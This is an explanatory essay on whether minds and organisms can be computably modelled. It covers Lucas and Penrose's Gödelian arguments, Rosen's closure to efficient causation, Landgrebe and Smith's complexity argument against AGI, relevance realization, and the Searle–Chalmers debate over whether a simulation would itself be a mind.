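| Claim about the idealised mind's mathematics | Compatible with the theory? |
|---|---|
| It matches the output of some Turing machine | Yes |
| The mind knows that it matches the output of some Turing machine | Yes |
| There is a particular Turing machine whose output the mind knows it matches | No |

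The last two rows are easy to confuse, but someone can know that a raffle has a winning ticket without knowing which ticket it is. Lucas's argument at most rules out the claim in the last row, and people who think the mind is a machine need only the claim in the first.

### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and extended it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He was more careful than Lucas, and first concluded only that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm". A sound system proves only true statements, so it is consistent. Chalmers accepts Penrose's first conclusion. The dispute is over whether people could be using a sound algorithm without being able to know it is sound.

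Penrose thought that if a system F captured our reasoning, we could inspect its axioms and see that they were true. We could also see that its rules were valid, since mathematicians would not rely on rules they found dubious. We would then know that F was sound.

Chalmers objects that F could be a simulation of a whole brain, which processes a statement and eventually answers "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but unlike those in a logic textbook, the rules might be as complicated as the brain itself, and nobody could tell by reading them whether they were valid. Scientists might one day discover from brain scans which program a person is running. That wouldn't help Penrose either, because the scans would be information from outside F, and Gödel's theorem limits only what F can prove from its own axioms and rules.

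Penrose's second argument avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to inspect F. Chalmers, who thinks it much the better of the two, simplifies it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose I know that F captures my reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound. I also know that F′ is sound, where F′ is F plus the true statement "I am F".
3. So I know that the Gödel statement of F′ is true.
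4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel statement. But F′ is F plus the knowledge that I am F, which now describes me.
5. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my reasoning.

The argument shows only that I can't know that I am F. Chalmers, with help from Daryl McCullough, also found a deeper problem in the second step. It arises with a statement S that amounts to "I do not believe S". If I believed S, I would believe something false. I am certain that I never believe anything false, so I conclude that I don't believe S. But that is what S claims, so I now believe S, which makes it false.

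Anyone who can do arithmetic, reason about their own beliefs and draw ordinary inferences will run into this contradiction if they are absolutely certain of their own soundness, whether or not they are a machine. Penrose blamed the contradiction in his argument on the assumption that a formal system captures our reasoning, but Chalmers's version suggests that the certainty is responsible. In a second article, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) formalized Penrose's argument, which requires a notion of truth that can apply to statements about truth. The argument is invalid in the natural system Koellner found for this.

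### Gödel's more cautious conclusion

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but did not think that his theorems proved it. In a lecture in 1951 he drew a weaker conclusion, that at least one of two things must be true:

- The human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine".
- There are mathematical problems that the human mind can never solve by any proof.

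Take an idealised mind that has unlimited time and never proves anything false. If the first alternative is false, some machine can prove exactly what this mind can, so the machine must be consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the machine can't prove its own consistency, so the mind can't prove the machine's consistency either. The mind can therefore never settle whether the machine is consistent, which makes the second alternative true.

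Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact", and Koellner shows that it follows rigorously once provability and truth are made precise. Gödel hoped that a better understanding of paradoxes about truth would lead to a proof of the first alternative. Koellner's second article makes that look unlikely, since neither alternative can be proved or refuted in the system it uses, and strengthening the assumptions about provability does not change the result.

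### Four positions on simulation and awareness

Penrose sorted views about the mind into four positions, which Chalmers quotes. In two of them, a computer could simulate everything the brain does, but they differ on whether the simulation would be aware.

| Position | Can a computer properly simulate the brain's activity? | Would the simulation be aware? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes, because the right computation produces awareness |
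| B | Yes | No, because computation alone cannot produce awareness |
| C | No | There could be no such simulation |
| D | Not stated | Not stated, but science cannot explain awareness |

Someone who holds position B can accept a complete computable model of human behaviour, but denies that running it would create a conscious mind. Penrose holds position C, which denies that such a model is possible. An argument for B therefore doesn't show that models will get people's behaviour wrong. Position D is about explanation, and Chalmers points out that it is compatible with the others. He combines it with A, since the right computation might produce awareness without explaining it.

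Position C is true only if some physical process in the brain is non-computable. Penrose suggested that this process might involve quantum gravity in microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes inside cells. Chalmers thinks that readers who reject the argument from Gödel have little reason to accept this suggestion.

### What would follow for partial models if Lucas or Penrose were right

Lucas himself thought that a machine could simulate any single piece of mind-like behaviour, but that no machine could simulate every piece. He compared this to the fact that for every whole number there is a greater one, although no number is greater than all the others. In his view, scientists could keep producing "illuminating" mechanical models of the mind, but there would always be more to say. This is close to the argument for many partial models, except that Lucas thought a complete model was impossible,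 not just unusable.

The missing piece would also be very small, because Lucas identified only a single kind of statement in logic, the machine's Gödel statement, that each machine could not prove. A psychologist who estimates how cautious people are when they press a button does not need a model that can prove its own Gödel statement. The argument also applies only to an idealised mathematician with endless time, because a real one proves only finitely many theorems and a program can store any finite list.

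Position C would matter more, because a non-computable process in the brain might affect everyday behaviour as well as mathematics. It might be like the red light in the box of two lights, which could ruin predictions of the green light if the two were connected. But researchers would notice the failed predictions and could find out where they occurred. A model's success at one task, such as judging the height of a ridge, would still be evidence that a computable model is good enough for that task.

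### Rosen's definition of a mechanism

Rosen's argument in *Life Itself* (1991) is about life in general. He called a system a mechanism if a computer can simulate all of its models. He held that every mechanism has one largest model, which contains all the information in its other models. Researchers could obtain each smaller model by ignoring some of the distinctions in the largest one, and could build the largest one by combining a set of smallest models. In the simple case of the imaginary person with six states, the models of alertness and mood combine into a model that distinguishes all six.

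According to Rosen, at least one model of an organism is impossible to simulate, so an organism is not a mechanism and has no largest model of this kind. Chu and Ho note that people often call this result Rosen's central theorem.

### The metabolism-repair system

Rosen's main example was a very abstract description of a cell. A cell turns nutrients into the substances it needs with the help of enzymes, proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions. Enzymes wear out, so the cell must replace them, and it also has to maintain whatever does the replacing. Rosen represented these activities by three functions:

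| Activity | Function | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | *f*(*a*) = *b* | turns nutrients *a* into products *b* |
| Repair | *Φ*(*b*) = *f* | uses the products to rebuild the metabolism |
| Replication | *β*(*f*) = *Φ* | uses the metabolism to rebuild the repair system |

"Replication" is a confusing name, because it has nothing to do with a cell dividing in two. In mathematical notation, if *A* is the set of possible nutrients, *B* the set of possible products and *H*(*A*, *B*) the set of possible metabolisms, the functions are

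*f*: *A* → *B*

*Φ*: *B* → *H*(*A*, *B*)

*β*: *H*(*A*, *B*) → *H*(*B*, *H*(*A*, *B*))

Something then has to rebuild *β*. If a fourth function did this, the cell would need a fifth to rebuild the fourth, and so on forever. Rosen avoided this by showing that under certain conditions the products *b* already determine *β*.

Arithmetic on a five-hour clock shows how. The clock runs from 0 to 4 and then returns to 0, so 8 counts as 3. Suppose every possible metabolism multiplies nutrients by a fixed number, and the repair system finds this number by multiplying the products by another fixed number.

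1. The metabolism multiplies by 4. It turns the nutrient 2 into 8, which counts as 3, so *b* is 3.
2. The repair system multiplies *b* by 3. The result is 9, which counts as 4, so it rebuilds the metabolism "multiply by 4".
3. Now suppose the repair system has been lost. The cell still has *b* = 3 and the metabolism "multiply by 4", so it needs the number that turns 3 into 4. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 turn 3 into 0, 3, 1, 4 and 2. Only 3 works, so the cell can rebuild the repair system.

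The third step works because different repair systems never turn *b* into the same metabolism. It would fail if *b* were 0, since every number times 0 is 0. It would also fail if any function at all could be a metabolism or a repair system. Of the 3,125 functions from five numbers to five numbers, the example allows only five as metabolisms. Juan-Carlos Letelier and colleagues found in 2006 that Rosen's construction generally needs a much smaller set of functions than he had suggested.

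### Closure to efficient causation

In Aristotle's terms, a thing's material cause is what it is made from, and its efficient cause is what makes it. The material causes of a house include bricks, and its efficient cause is the builder. In Rosen's cell, nutrients are the material cause of the products and the metabolism is their efficient cause.

A system is closed to efficient causation if it produces all its own efficient causes. Rosen's cell is closed because the repair system makes the metabolism, replication makes the repair system, and the products determine replication. The cell is open to materials, since it has to take in food. A car is not closed to efficient causation, because it needs a mechanic when its engine wears out.

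Rosen's inference from closure to non-computability goes, in outline, like this:

1. If an organism were a mechanism, its largest model could be put together from models of separate parts.
2. In such a model, nothing can be both a maker and, at the end of a chain, a product of what it makes. Anyone who kept asking what makes each part would eventually arrive at something outside the system.
3. In an organism, the chain of makers returns to where it began.
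4. So an organism is not a mechanism, and a computer cannot simulate all its models.

The last line leaves open that a computer can simulate some of them. In 1993 Rosen applied the argument to the mind and the brain. He held that closed loops of causation are a proper subject for science, and that any material system containing such loops must have some models that cannot be simulated. Other aspects of the same system could still have computable models. His ideas influenced a more recent argument that no program could work out what is relevant to it the way organisms do.

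### The two premises that fail

In *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, Chu and Ho set out Rosen's proof and suggested that it might be flawed. In a later article on computational realisations of living systems, they identified two premises that the proof needs and judged both unjustified.

One is that, for a mechanism, dividing the whole into simpler descriptions is the reverse of building it from parts. Ordinary machines make this doubtful. Two separate gears with ten positions each have a hundred combinations. If their teeth mesh, turning one turns the other, and only ten combinations remain. Someone who described each gear separately and then combined the descriptions would get a hundred states instead of ten. They would have to add a fact about how the gears fit together, even though a pair of meshed gears is clearly a machine.

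The other premise concerns models that describe what the parts of a system do for one another, such as the diagram of *f*, *Φ* and *β*. Rosen assumed that if a machine has such a model, some model based on the machine's states refines it. But a chart showing that a garage repairs a firm's vans, and that the vans deliver the garage's spare parts, describes who does what and does not group the states of the vans. If Rosen's diagram is like the chart, then a result about the largest way of distinguishing a system's states does not apply to it, and the second step of the inference has no support.

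Chu and Ho proved that every system with finitely many states has a largest model. Having a largest model was also supposed to distinguish machines from organisms, but an organism could lack one only if it had infinitely many states, which would need a separate argument.

### Computable versions of closure

In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart replied to Rosen more directly. They wrote closure to efficient causation as an expression in the lambda calculus, the formal language that Alonzo Church used to define computability. Functions in this language can take other functions as inputs and return functions, so a function can produce another function in one step and be produced in a different step. A Turing machine can calculate anything that a person can calculate in the lambda calculus.

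Three very simple functions are enough to form a loop of the kind Rosen described:

- *b* takes any input and gives back a function that always returns that input.
- *f* always returns *b*.
- *Φ* always returns *f*.

For any nutrient *a*, *f*(*a*) is *b*. *Φ*(*b*) is *f*, and *b*(*f*) is *Φ*, a function that always returns *f*. Because *b* itself carries out replication, each of the three functions produces another, and nothing outside the loop is needed to produce any of them. A programmer can define all three in three lines of an ordinary language such as Python. They are far too simple to be a metabolism, but they show that a system whose parts all produce one another can still be computable.

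In a 2010 simulation that is closer to chemistry, Gabriel Piedrafita and colleagues modelled three interlocking cycles of reactions in which the system makes every catalyst it needs, while the catalysts steadily break down. If the system starts with enough of one catalyst, it produces the others and settles into a steady state. If it starts with too little, it dies out. It can also recover after losing one of its catalysts completely.

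Wells's *In Defence of Mechanism* calls Rosen's attack on mechanism "fundamentally misconceived" and notes that critics of computational models in ecological psychology, which studies how animals perceive and act in their surroundings, had relied on it. Mossio and colleagues were more cautious. They thought closure might not capture everything that matters about life, and that a richer definition could create real obstacles to computation. Rejecting Rosen's proof that organisms are not computable does not require accepting that they are.

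### Rosen's defenders

Aloisius Louie, a former student of Rosen's, replied to Chu and Ho's first article in 2007. He argued that they had used the wrong definition of a mechanism and that this made their criticism "null and void". Chu and Ho (2007) answered him in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines*. Louie's objection was to the first article, so it does not by itself answer Chu and Ho's later criticism of the two premises.

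Louie himself claimed that a living system must have non-computable models. This gives Rosen's supporters an answer to the simulations, because a computable model of a self-repairing cell doesn't show that every model of the cell is computable. The answer is logically correct, but it makes the claim hard to test, because they can count each successful simulation as one of the computable models while the non-computable one remains to be found. Their case would be stronger if they could name a question about an actual organism that requires a non-computable model to answer.

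Letelier and colleagues, including the biochemists Athel Cornish-Bowden and María Luz Cárdenas, defended a different part of Rosen's work. They found his mathematics obscure and corrected some of it, but thought closure was valuable for understanding how metabolism works. In 2010 they treated the claim that organisms must make their own catalysts as uncontroversial, and the conclusion that a computer therefore can't simulate them as disputed. Separating the two seems right, because biologists can use the idea of closure, and even simulate it, without the theorem.

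### What would follow for partial models if Rosen were right

If Rosen's theorem were true, no single computable model of an organism would contain everything in the organism's other models, and researchers could not build such a model by joining computable ones. But they could still use each computable model separately. A system can also be predictable even if a model of it is non-computable. Suppose that an infinite row of boxes never changes, and that box *n* contains a ball exactly when program *n* halts. No program can determine for every box whether it contains a ball, but we can easily predict that every box will contain tomorrow what it contains today.

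The fly brain model leaves out metabolism and repair, yet it predicted which neurons would make a fly extend its proboscis. Its predictions cover a short period in which the fly's neurons hardly change. Over weeks, the fly replaces many of the proteins in those neurons. If Rosen's theorem is true, modellers have reason to doubt that adding a computable model of repair would be enough to extend the model to those weeks. Whether or not the theorem is true, they would have to test the combined model on flies to find out how long its predictions stayed accurate.

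## The claim that brains are too complex, and their problems too open-ended, to be modelled

Penrose and Rosen argued that minds or organisms do something that no computer can reproduce. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith claim instead that nobody will ever have the equations needed to model the brain. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and they do not say that its workings would be uncomputable if we knew them.

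### The argument from complexity

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, aim their argument at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could cope with the world at least as well as people do. It goes roughly like this:

1. To build such a machine, engineers would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, they need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
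3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

The third step, the claim that complex systems have no "synoptic and adequate" models, matters most for models of the mind. Landgrebe and Smith define the two words together, to describe models that would let engineers build AI systems that meet all the requirements for emulating intelligence. A model could be inadequate for that one very demanding purpose and still be good enough for measuring how cautious people are.

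Landgrebe and Smith agree that partial models exist. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they write that machines can partly emulate the human mind and body, as a weather forecast partly emulates the weather. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they call some partial models of complex systems perfectly computable, and give the example of language models that produce mostly correct grammar. They deny that there will ever be a complete model of the mind, but there could still be many useful partial ones.

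They conclude that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system, because drugs that disturb only some of the brain's processes can badly impair thinking. This may be a good reason to doubt that software that models only part of the brain would be intelligent. But a psychologist can still use the diffusion model to find out whether a drug makes people less cautious.

### Seven features of complex systems

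In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, Simon (2023) explains the seven features that Landgrebe and Smith assign to complex systems. The last column gives simple examples.

| Feature | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Parts come and go, and the system's boundaries can shift | A brain gains and loses synapses |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part interact differently, and can change roles | Some neurons excite others, and some inhibit them |
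| Force overlay | Several of the basic forces of physics act at once | Gravity pulls on the blood while electrical forces move charged particles in neurons |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the system's possible states do not predict its path | Two people with similar abilities form very different habits |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down | The brain runs on sugar from the blood |
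| Context dependence | The line between the system and its surroundings keeps moving | A shopping list takes over some of the work of memory |
| Chaos | Small differences at the start can become large ones later | A chance meeting changes someone's career |

Landgrebe and Smith call a system with none of these features a "logic system", and they count every computer as one. In their view, one feature is enough to make a system complex. Simon calls a system with all seven "fully complex". Simon doubts that the brain is such a system, because scientists still disagree about how much chaos a healthy brain has.

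### How chaos limits a forecast

Imagine a dial with marks from 0 to 1,000, where 1,000 is the same point as 0. Every second, the pointer jumps to double its current number, and the count starts again from 0 when it passes 1,000. From 314 it goes to 628, then to 1,256, which counts as 256. Suppose someone misreads the starting position as 315 and forecasts from there.

| Seconds | Actual position | Forecast | Error |
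|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 314 | 315 | 1 |
| 3 | 512 | 520 | 8 |
| 6 | 96 | 160 | 64 |
| 9 | 768 | 280 | 488 |

The error doubles every second. It can never be more than 500, which is halfway round the dial, so after nine seconds the forecast is useless.

If the error starts at *e* and we can tolerate an error of *E*, the forecast is good enough for about log₂(*E*/*e*) seconds. With a starting error of 1 and a tolerance of 100, it lasts six full seconds. Reading the dial a thousand times more precisely extends this to sixteen. Every ten extra seconds require another thousandfold improvement, so better instruments soon stop helping much.

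Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes Landgrebe and Smith's claim that even an approximate model of a complex system is "predestined to fail", because its results will deviate exponentially from reality. Errors in forecasting the dial also grow exponentially, but a six-second forecast is still fine. Rapaport suggests that the passage is about problems that take too long to compute. That is a different obstacle. Forecasting the dial takes only one doubling per second, so extending the forecast would require a better reading of the dial rather than a faster computer.

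### What chaos leaves predictable

We can also predict the pointer's long-run behaviour without knowing where it started. From nearly every starting position, it spends half its time in the lower half of the dial. If the starting position is random, the sequence of halves it visits has the same statistics as tosses of a fair coin, so we can forecast how often it will be in the lower half the same way we forecast the number of heads.

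Weather and climate differ in the same way. Forecasters can usually predict whether it will rain tomorrow, but not whether it will rain a year from tomorrow. Anyone can still predict that Paris will be warmer in July than in January, because the seasons depend on sunlight and not on the exact state of the air today. Climate scientists predict averages and ranges, not the weather on a particular afternoon in 2090.

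Landgrebe and Smith, in *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, doubt that anyone can reliably predict the climate for the next hundred years. Chaos alone does not justify this doubt, because a chaotic system's averages can still be predictable, as with how often the pointer is in the lower half of the dial. A better reason for caution is that the averages can change, as they do when greenhouse gases warm the planet. Past records are then a poor guide, so forecasters need to know what is changing and how the system responds.

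### Changing averages and non-ergodic systems

In an ergodic system, watching one example for a long time gives the same averages as looking at many examples at once. The dial is chaotic but ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith rely most on the claim that brains and their surroundings are not ergodic, and they borrow an illustration from the physicist Ole Peters.

In each round of a gamble, a person's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across many people grows by 5% a round. But someone who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what they had, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, a person with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 cents after a hundred rounds. The expected average is about $13,000, because a few very lucky people have nearly all the money.

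This matters for programs that learn from examples, because success on past cases is a guide to future ones only if both come from the same distribution. Saba (2022), in a review of the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, uses self-driving cars to explain the problem. As more of them are on the roads, they may change how everyone drives, which would make their training data out of date. Psychologists have a milder version of this problem. For example, the smaller successors to Centaur did much worse in unfamiliar experiments.

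A non-ergodic system can still have an exact model. The rule for the gamble fits in one sentence, and from it we can calculate both the $13,000 and the 52 cents. If one feature is enough to make a system complex, then the dial and the gamble are both complex systems with complete models, and the third step of the argument is false as it stands. Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, and they may well be right. But in that case the obstacle to modelling those systems is that nobody knows their rules, since non-ergodicity alone does not rule out a model.

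Landgrebe and Smith argue much the same in their 2026 article. They claim that we cannot get a complex system's equations, parameters and starting conditions, not that its behaviour is uncomputable once we know its equations. For a human brain, they say, we would need the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. Nobody will measure that, but a model needs it only if it has to track every particle. The fly brain model leaves out nearly all such detail, and most of its predictions were right.

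They also predict that machines will fail tests whose material is constantly renewed, because machines cannot handle sequences of symbols absent from their training. Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams reported in November 2026, counts against this, since mathematicians had found no earlier proof for Claude to copy. It is weaker evidence about everyday situations, such as a conversation or a busy street, which lack the fixed rules of mathematics.

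### Impossible, or only very hard?

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something can be impossible with today's technology, under the laws of physics, or for mathematical reasons, like a general solution to the halting problem. When they call something impossible, they mostly mean the third kind.

Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith have no proof that complex systems can't be modelled, whereas logicians have proved that the halting problem can't be solved. Landgrebe and Smith go through the known methods and argue that each one fails, which at most shows that nobody knows how to model such systems yet. To rule out new methods, they say that finding one would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never happen. Rapaport seems right to reply that hunter-gatherers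 could not have imagined calculus either, and that a great physicist's opinion is not a proof.

He also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith ask for too much, because people act on incomplete knowledge all the time, and a balloonist can fly without calculating the path of every atom of gas. Landgrebe and Smith reply that their argument does not depend on a perfect copy. They say nobody knows how to model even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation, however roughly. This answers his objection, but it is still a claim about what people know now.

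In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument and added a chapter on the status of physics. The 2026 article uses that chapter to answer the common objection that the brain is a physical system and a universal computer could simulate any physical system. They reply that the claim about universal computers is a conjecture, and that physics gives us good models mainly of artificial or highly idealised situations. They add that even if a brain could be simulated in principle, this would be compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability" of the model.

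That concedes most of Rapaport's point. We may never obtain a model that is out of reach in practice, but it is not impossible in the way that a program that solves the halting problem is. Yet the article still calls AGI mathematically impossible.

The second edition also discusses practical skills, which work below the level of consciousness. Landgrebe and Smith think no training data about such skills could ever exist. But people can record a skill they cannot describe, for instance by filming someone riding a bicycle and measuring the forces on the handlebars.

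### Copying a particular mind, or making another of the same type

Simon points out that "emulating" a hurricane could mean predicting exactly when and where a particular hurricane, now out at sea, will reach land, or it could mean producing a simulated hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. The second can be possible even if the first is not.

If someone builds a second dial with the same rule as the first and starts its pointer almost anywhere, the two pointers will soon be in different positions, but their long-run averages will be the same. The second dial predicts the first one's position badly, but it still works properly as a dial. Similarly, engineers might be unable to predict what a particular person will think next year, yet be able to build something that thinks the way people do. They would still have to find the rules, and Simon does not claim to have shown that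 they can.

Landgrebe and Smith argue in the 2026 article that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But a real brain doesn't predict an open environment either. Simon uses this point against what he calls the argument from coping, according to which people cope with complex surroundings, so a machine that coped as well would need adequate and synoptic models of them. Simon replies that people cope with hurricanes using rough and often faulty models, and that computer models are among the best we have. If rough models are enough for coping, a machine does not need better ones, and if they aren't, people do not cope either. Landgrebe and Smith have accepted that such an argument is flawed, but deny that their book relies on it.

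Approximate models can also be very accurate. There is no general exact solution for the motion of even three bodies under gravity, but approximations were good enough for two missions Simon mentions. NASA's DART deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid's small moon, and OSIRIS-REx brought back a sample from another asteroid.

The difference between a particular mind and a type of mind matters a lot to people who hope to survive as a digital copy, because a copy that soon diverged from them might not be what they wanted. Simon notes that even then, divergence doesn't settle whether they have survived, since a person can change over the years and remain the same person. The difference matters much less to psychologists who, like users of the diffusion model, want to predict averages.

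### Building something without a model of it

Saba, who finds much of the book convincing, objects that engineers can build things they cannot model. A programmer can write a program that changes its own instructions as an ordinary computer runs it. No general method can predict what all such programs will do, because such a method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In an essay for Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader similarly argues that people build complex systems they don't understand "all the time". The reader adds that the brain does much besides thinking, and that nobody knows how much of the brain an engineer would have to emulate.

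Anyone with a copy of the program in Saba's example has a complete model of each step it takes, as with the Game of Life, but no shortcut to its long-run results. That is still enough to cast doubt on the second step of Landgrebe and Smith's argument, since the programmer did not need to predict the program's behaviour to build it.

Landgrebe and Smith would say that a trained neural network is also a mathematical model. In their 2023 article they call it "implicit" mathematics, because a machine finds the equation by fitting data and nobody writes it down. They think that implicit models of complex systems will fall short too. But this reply weakens their argument. Engineers may not need a model if the word means something that people understand and use to make predictions. But if any working program counts as a model, the limits of human mathematicians no longer show that the mind can't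 be modelled. The case would then have to rest on the claim that the available data will always be inadequate, which someone would need to show for each capacity separately.

### Deciding what matters

Suppose a woman is playing chess with her nephew and is about to win. A chess program in her place would have a well-defined problem, with a starting position, a set of legal moves and a goal. But although the rules of chess give her no reason to look at the boy's face, she notices that he is close to tears and decides that the best thing to do is lose.

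Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that all organisms, including bacteria, have to pick out what is relevant before they can solve a problem. They live in a "large world", where any number of things might matter and few problems come well defined. Picking out what is relevant, which the paper calls "relevance realization", turns an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. What is relevant depends on the organism as well as on its surroundings. A porpoise and a single-celled paramecium both swim in water, but the paramecium is so small that water is like thick syrup to it, while the thickness hardly affects the porpoise, which needs a streamlined body.

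An algorithm, they say, lives in a "small world" that a programmer has already defined. Their argument that no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization includes these steps:

1. To search for what is relevant, an algorithm needs a well-defined set of possibilities to search.
2. Nobody can list in advance everything that might be relevant, and relevant things have no property in common that would pick them out.
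3. A second algorithm could choose the set for the first, but it would need a set of its own, and so on forever.
4. Rules of thumb do not help, because an organism has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can choose one.
5. Organisms do manage to find what is relevant, so they must do it in some other way.

Their positive account starts from the fact that organisms make and maintain themselves and can die. This gives organisms goals of their own, so some things are good or bad for them. An organism's goals, actions and opportunities then continually reshape one another.

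Jaeger and colleagues do not rule out computable models. They distinguish simulating a process from claiming that the process is a computation, and accept that a program can mimic relevance realization "superficially". They also say that treating thinking as problem solving can be very useful, since it shows how quickly the number of possible solutions grows and why people need rules of thumb. But they warn that scientists who study agency and cognition *only* with computational methods are likely to miss the point.

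### Simulating a process that is not solving a stated problem

There is a good reply to the stronger claim that no program could fully capture the process. The regress in the third step affects an algorithm that has to choose its own problem, but a program can simulate something without solving the problem that the thing faces. For example, an astronomer's program calculates the next position of Mars, although Mars moves without calculating anything.

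A biologist who simulates a bacterium swimming towards sugar has to describe the cell's molecules and the rules by which they react, but does not have to list what is relevant to the bacterium. If the simulated cell turns towards sugar and ignores a harmless dye, it does so because sugar fits its receptors and the dye does not. The biologist's problem, calculating the cell's next state from its current one, is well defined even if the bacterium's problem is not. Likewise, a simulated brain would not need a list of everything in the world that might matter, because a real brain has only the signals that reach it from the body and the senses.

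Circular dependence does not make a process uncomputable, as the reply to Rosen showed with three small functions that produced one another. The same reply applies if Jaeger and colleagues object that no algorithm can take goals, actions and opportunities one at a time because each depends on the others. Jaeger and colleagues also compare the limits of algorithms with Gödel's theorem, and ask whether it is surprising that the world cannot be completely formalised if mathematics cannot. This is only an analogy, because Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, and a program can simulate every step of a process even if nobody can prove everything about where it will lead.

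Novelty is a more serious difficulty. The biologist has to decide beforehand which molecules the program includes. Some bacteria have evolved to digest plastic, and a simulation that didn't include plastic could never predict that. A program that simulated every atom might, but nobody could run one for a whole population of bacteria over many generations. Jaeger and colleagues are therefore right that a model whose builder fixes the possibilities in advance will miss some of what organisms do.

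This limits what a partial model can cover, but the model can still be useful because the scientist can decide what is relevant before running it. The fly brain model leaves out hunger, but its builders could still use it to find neurons that control feeding because they had already chosen that question.

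## When a running model of a mind would itself be a mind

Even if Penrose, Rosen, and Landgrebe and Smith were all wrong, and engineers one day ran a program that reproduced everything a human brain does, people would still disagree about whether the program had a mind or only described one. Three simpler simulations show why.

- A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.
- A simulated stomach doesn't digest anything.
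- A simulated calculator does add. If a phone app imitates an old pocket calculator and gives 15 for 7 + 8, someone can use the answer to pay a bill.

Whether a running model of a mind would itself be a mind depends on whether thinking and feeling are more like digestion or more like addition. Digestion has to break down food, just as rain has to contain water, so a computer model of either is not the real thing. But anything that reliably gives the right sums is adding, whatever its parts are made of.

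The calculator isn't a perfect comparison. The app does everything the old calculator did, but that never included understanding numbers. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, points out that when a calculator displays "844$", this means something to its user but nothing to the calculator.

### Searle's argument that simulation is not duplication

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the answers seem to come from a native speaker. The person is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but doesn't understand any Chinese.

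In 1990 Searle put the argument more briefly. In outline, it goes like this:

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their form alone.
2. Thoughts have meaning. They are about things.
3. Form is not enough to produce meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

Searle accepted that something other than a brain might think, if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But the program could run on almost anything, and he saw no reason to expect that running it would give stones or water pipes those powers.

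The standard reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in their head. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese. Others replied that the program might simulate every neuron of a Chinese speaker. Searle imagined the person running that program by opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and thought it absurd to say that the person and the pipes together understood anything.

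Many readers share the intuition that this is absurd, but it is weak evidence, because we have no experience of anything like such a system and nobody could ever watch one at work. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. If each passed on one signal a second, a person turning one valve a second would need about three million years to simulate one second of thought.

### Chalmers's reply that organisation is enough

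In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) replies that Searle confuses a program with a computer running it. A program is a set of symbols that does nothing by itself. When a computer runs the program, voltages in one circuit change the voltages in another, much as neurons affect one another.

Chalmers calls the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another its causal topology. He calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives any change that preserves this pattern. Flying isn't one, because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as one in the air. Digestion isn't one either, because if someone gradually replaced the parts of a stomach and its contents with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, at some point no food would be broken down. Adding is an organisational invariant, which is why the phone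 app can add.

According to Chalmers, most mental properties survive any change to a system that preserves its pattern of causes and effects. We define some of these properties, such as learning and perceiving, by what they do, so any system with the same pattern has them. He makes an exception for properties that depend partly on the surroundings. For example, a person who knows that it is raining in their street no longer knows this once the rain stops, even if nothing in their brain has changed.

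Conscious experience is harder, because we don't seem to define the look of red by anything it does. Chalmers therefore argues by supposing the opposite of what he wants to prove:

1. Suppose that two systems have the same causal topology but different experiences. One is made of neurons and sees red. The other is made of silicon and sees blue.
2. Turn the first into the second by replacing a few neurons at a time with chips that do the same job. Somewhere in the series, there must be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts and yet have different experiences.
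3. In the first of these two, install the chips next to the neurons they would replace, with a switch between them.
4. Flip the switch back and forth. The person's experience changes from red to blue and back again.
5. The causal topology stays the same throughout, so the person goes on saying and doing the same things and never notices.

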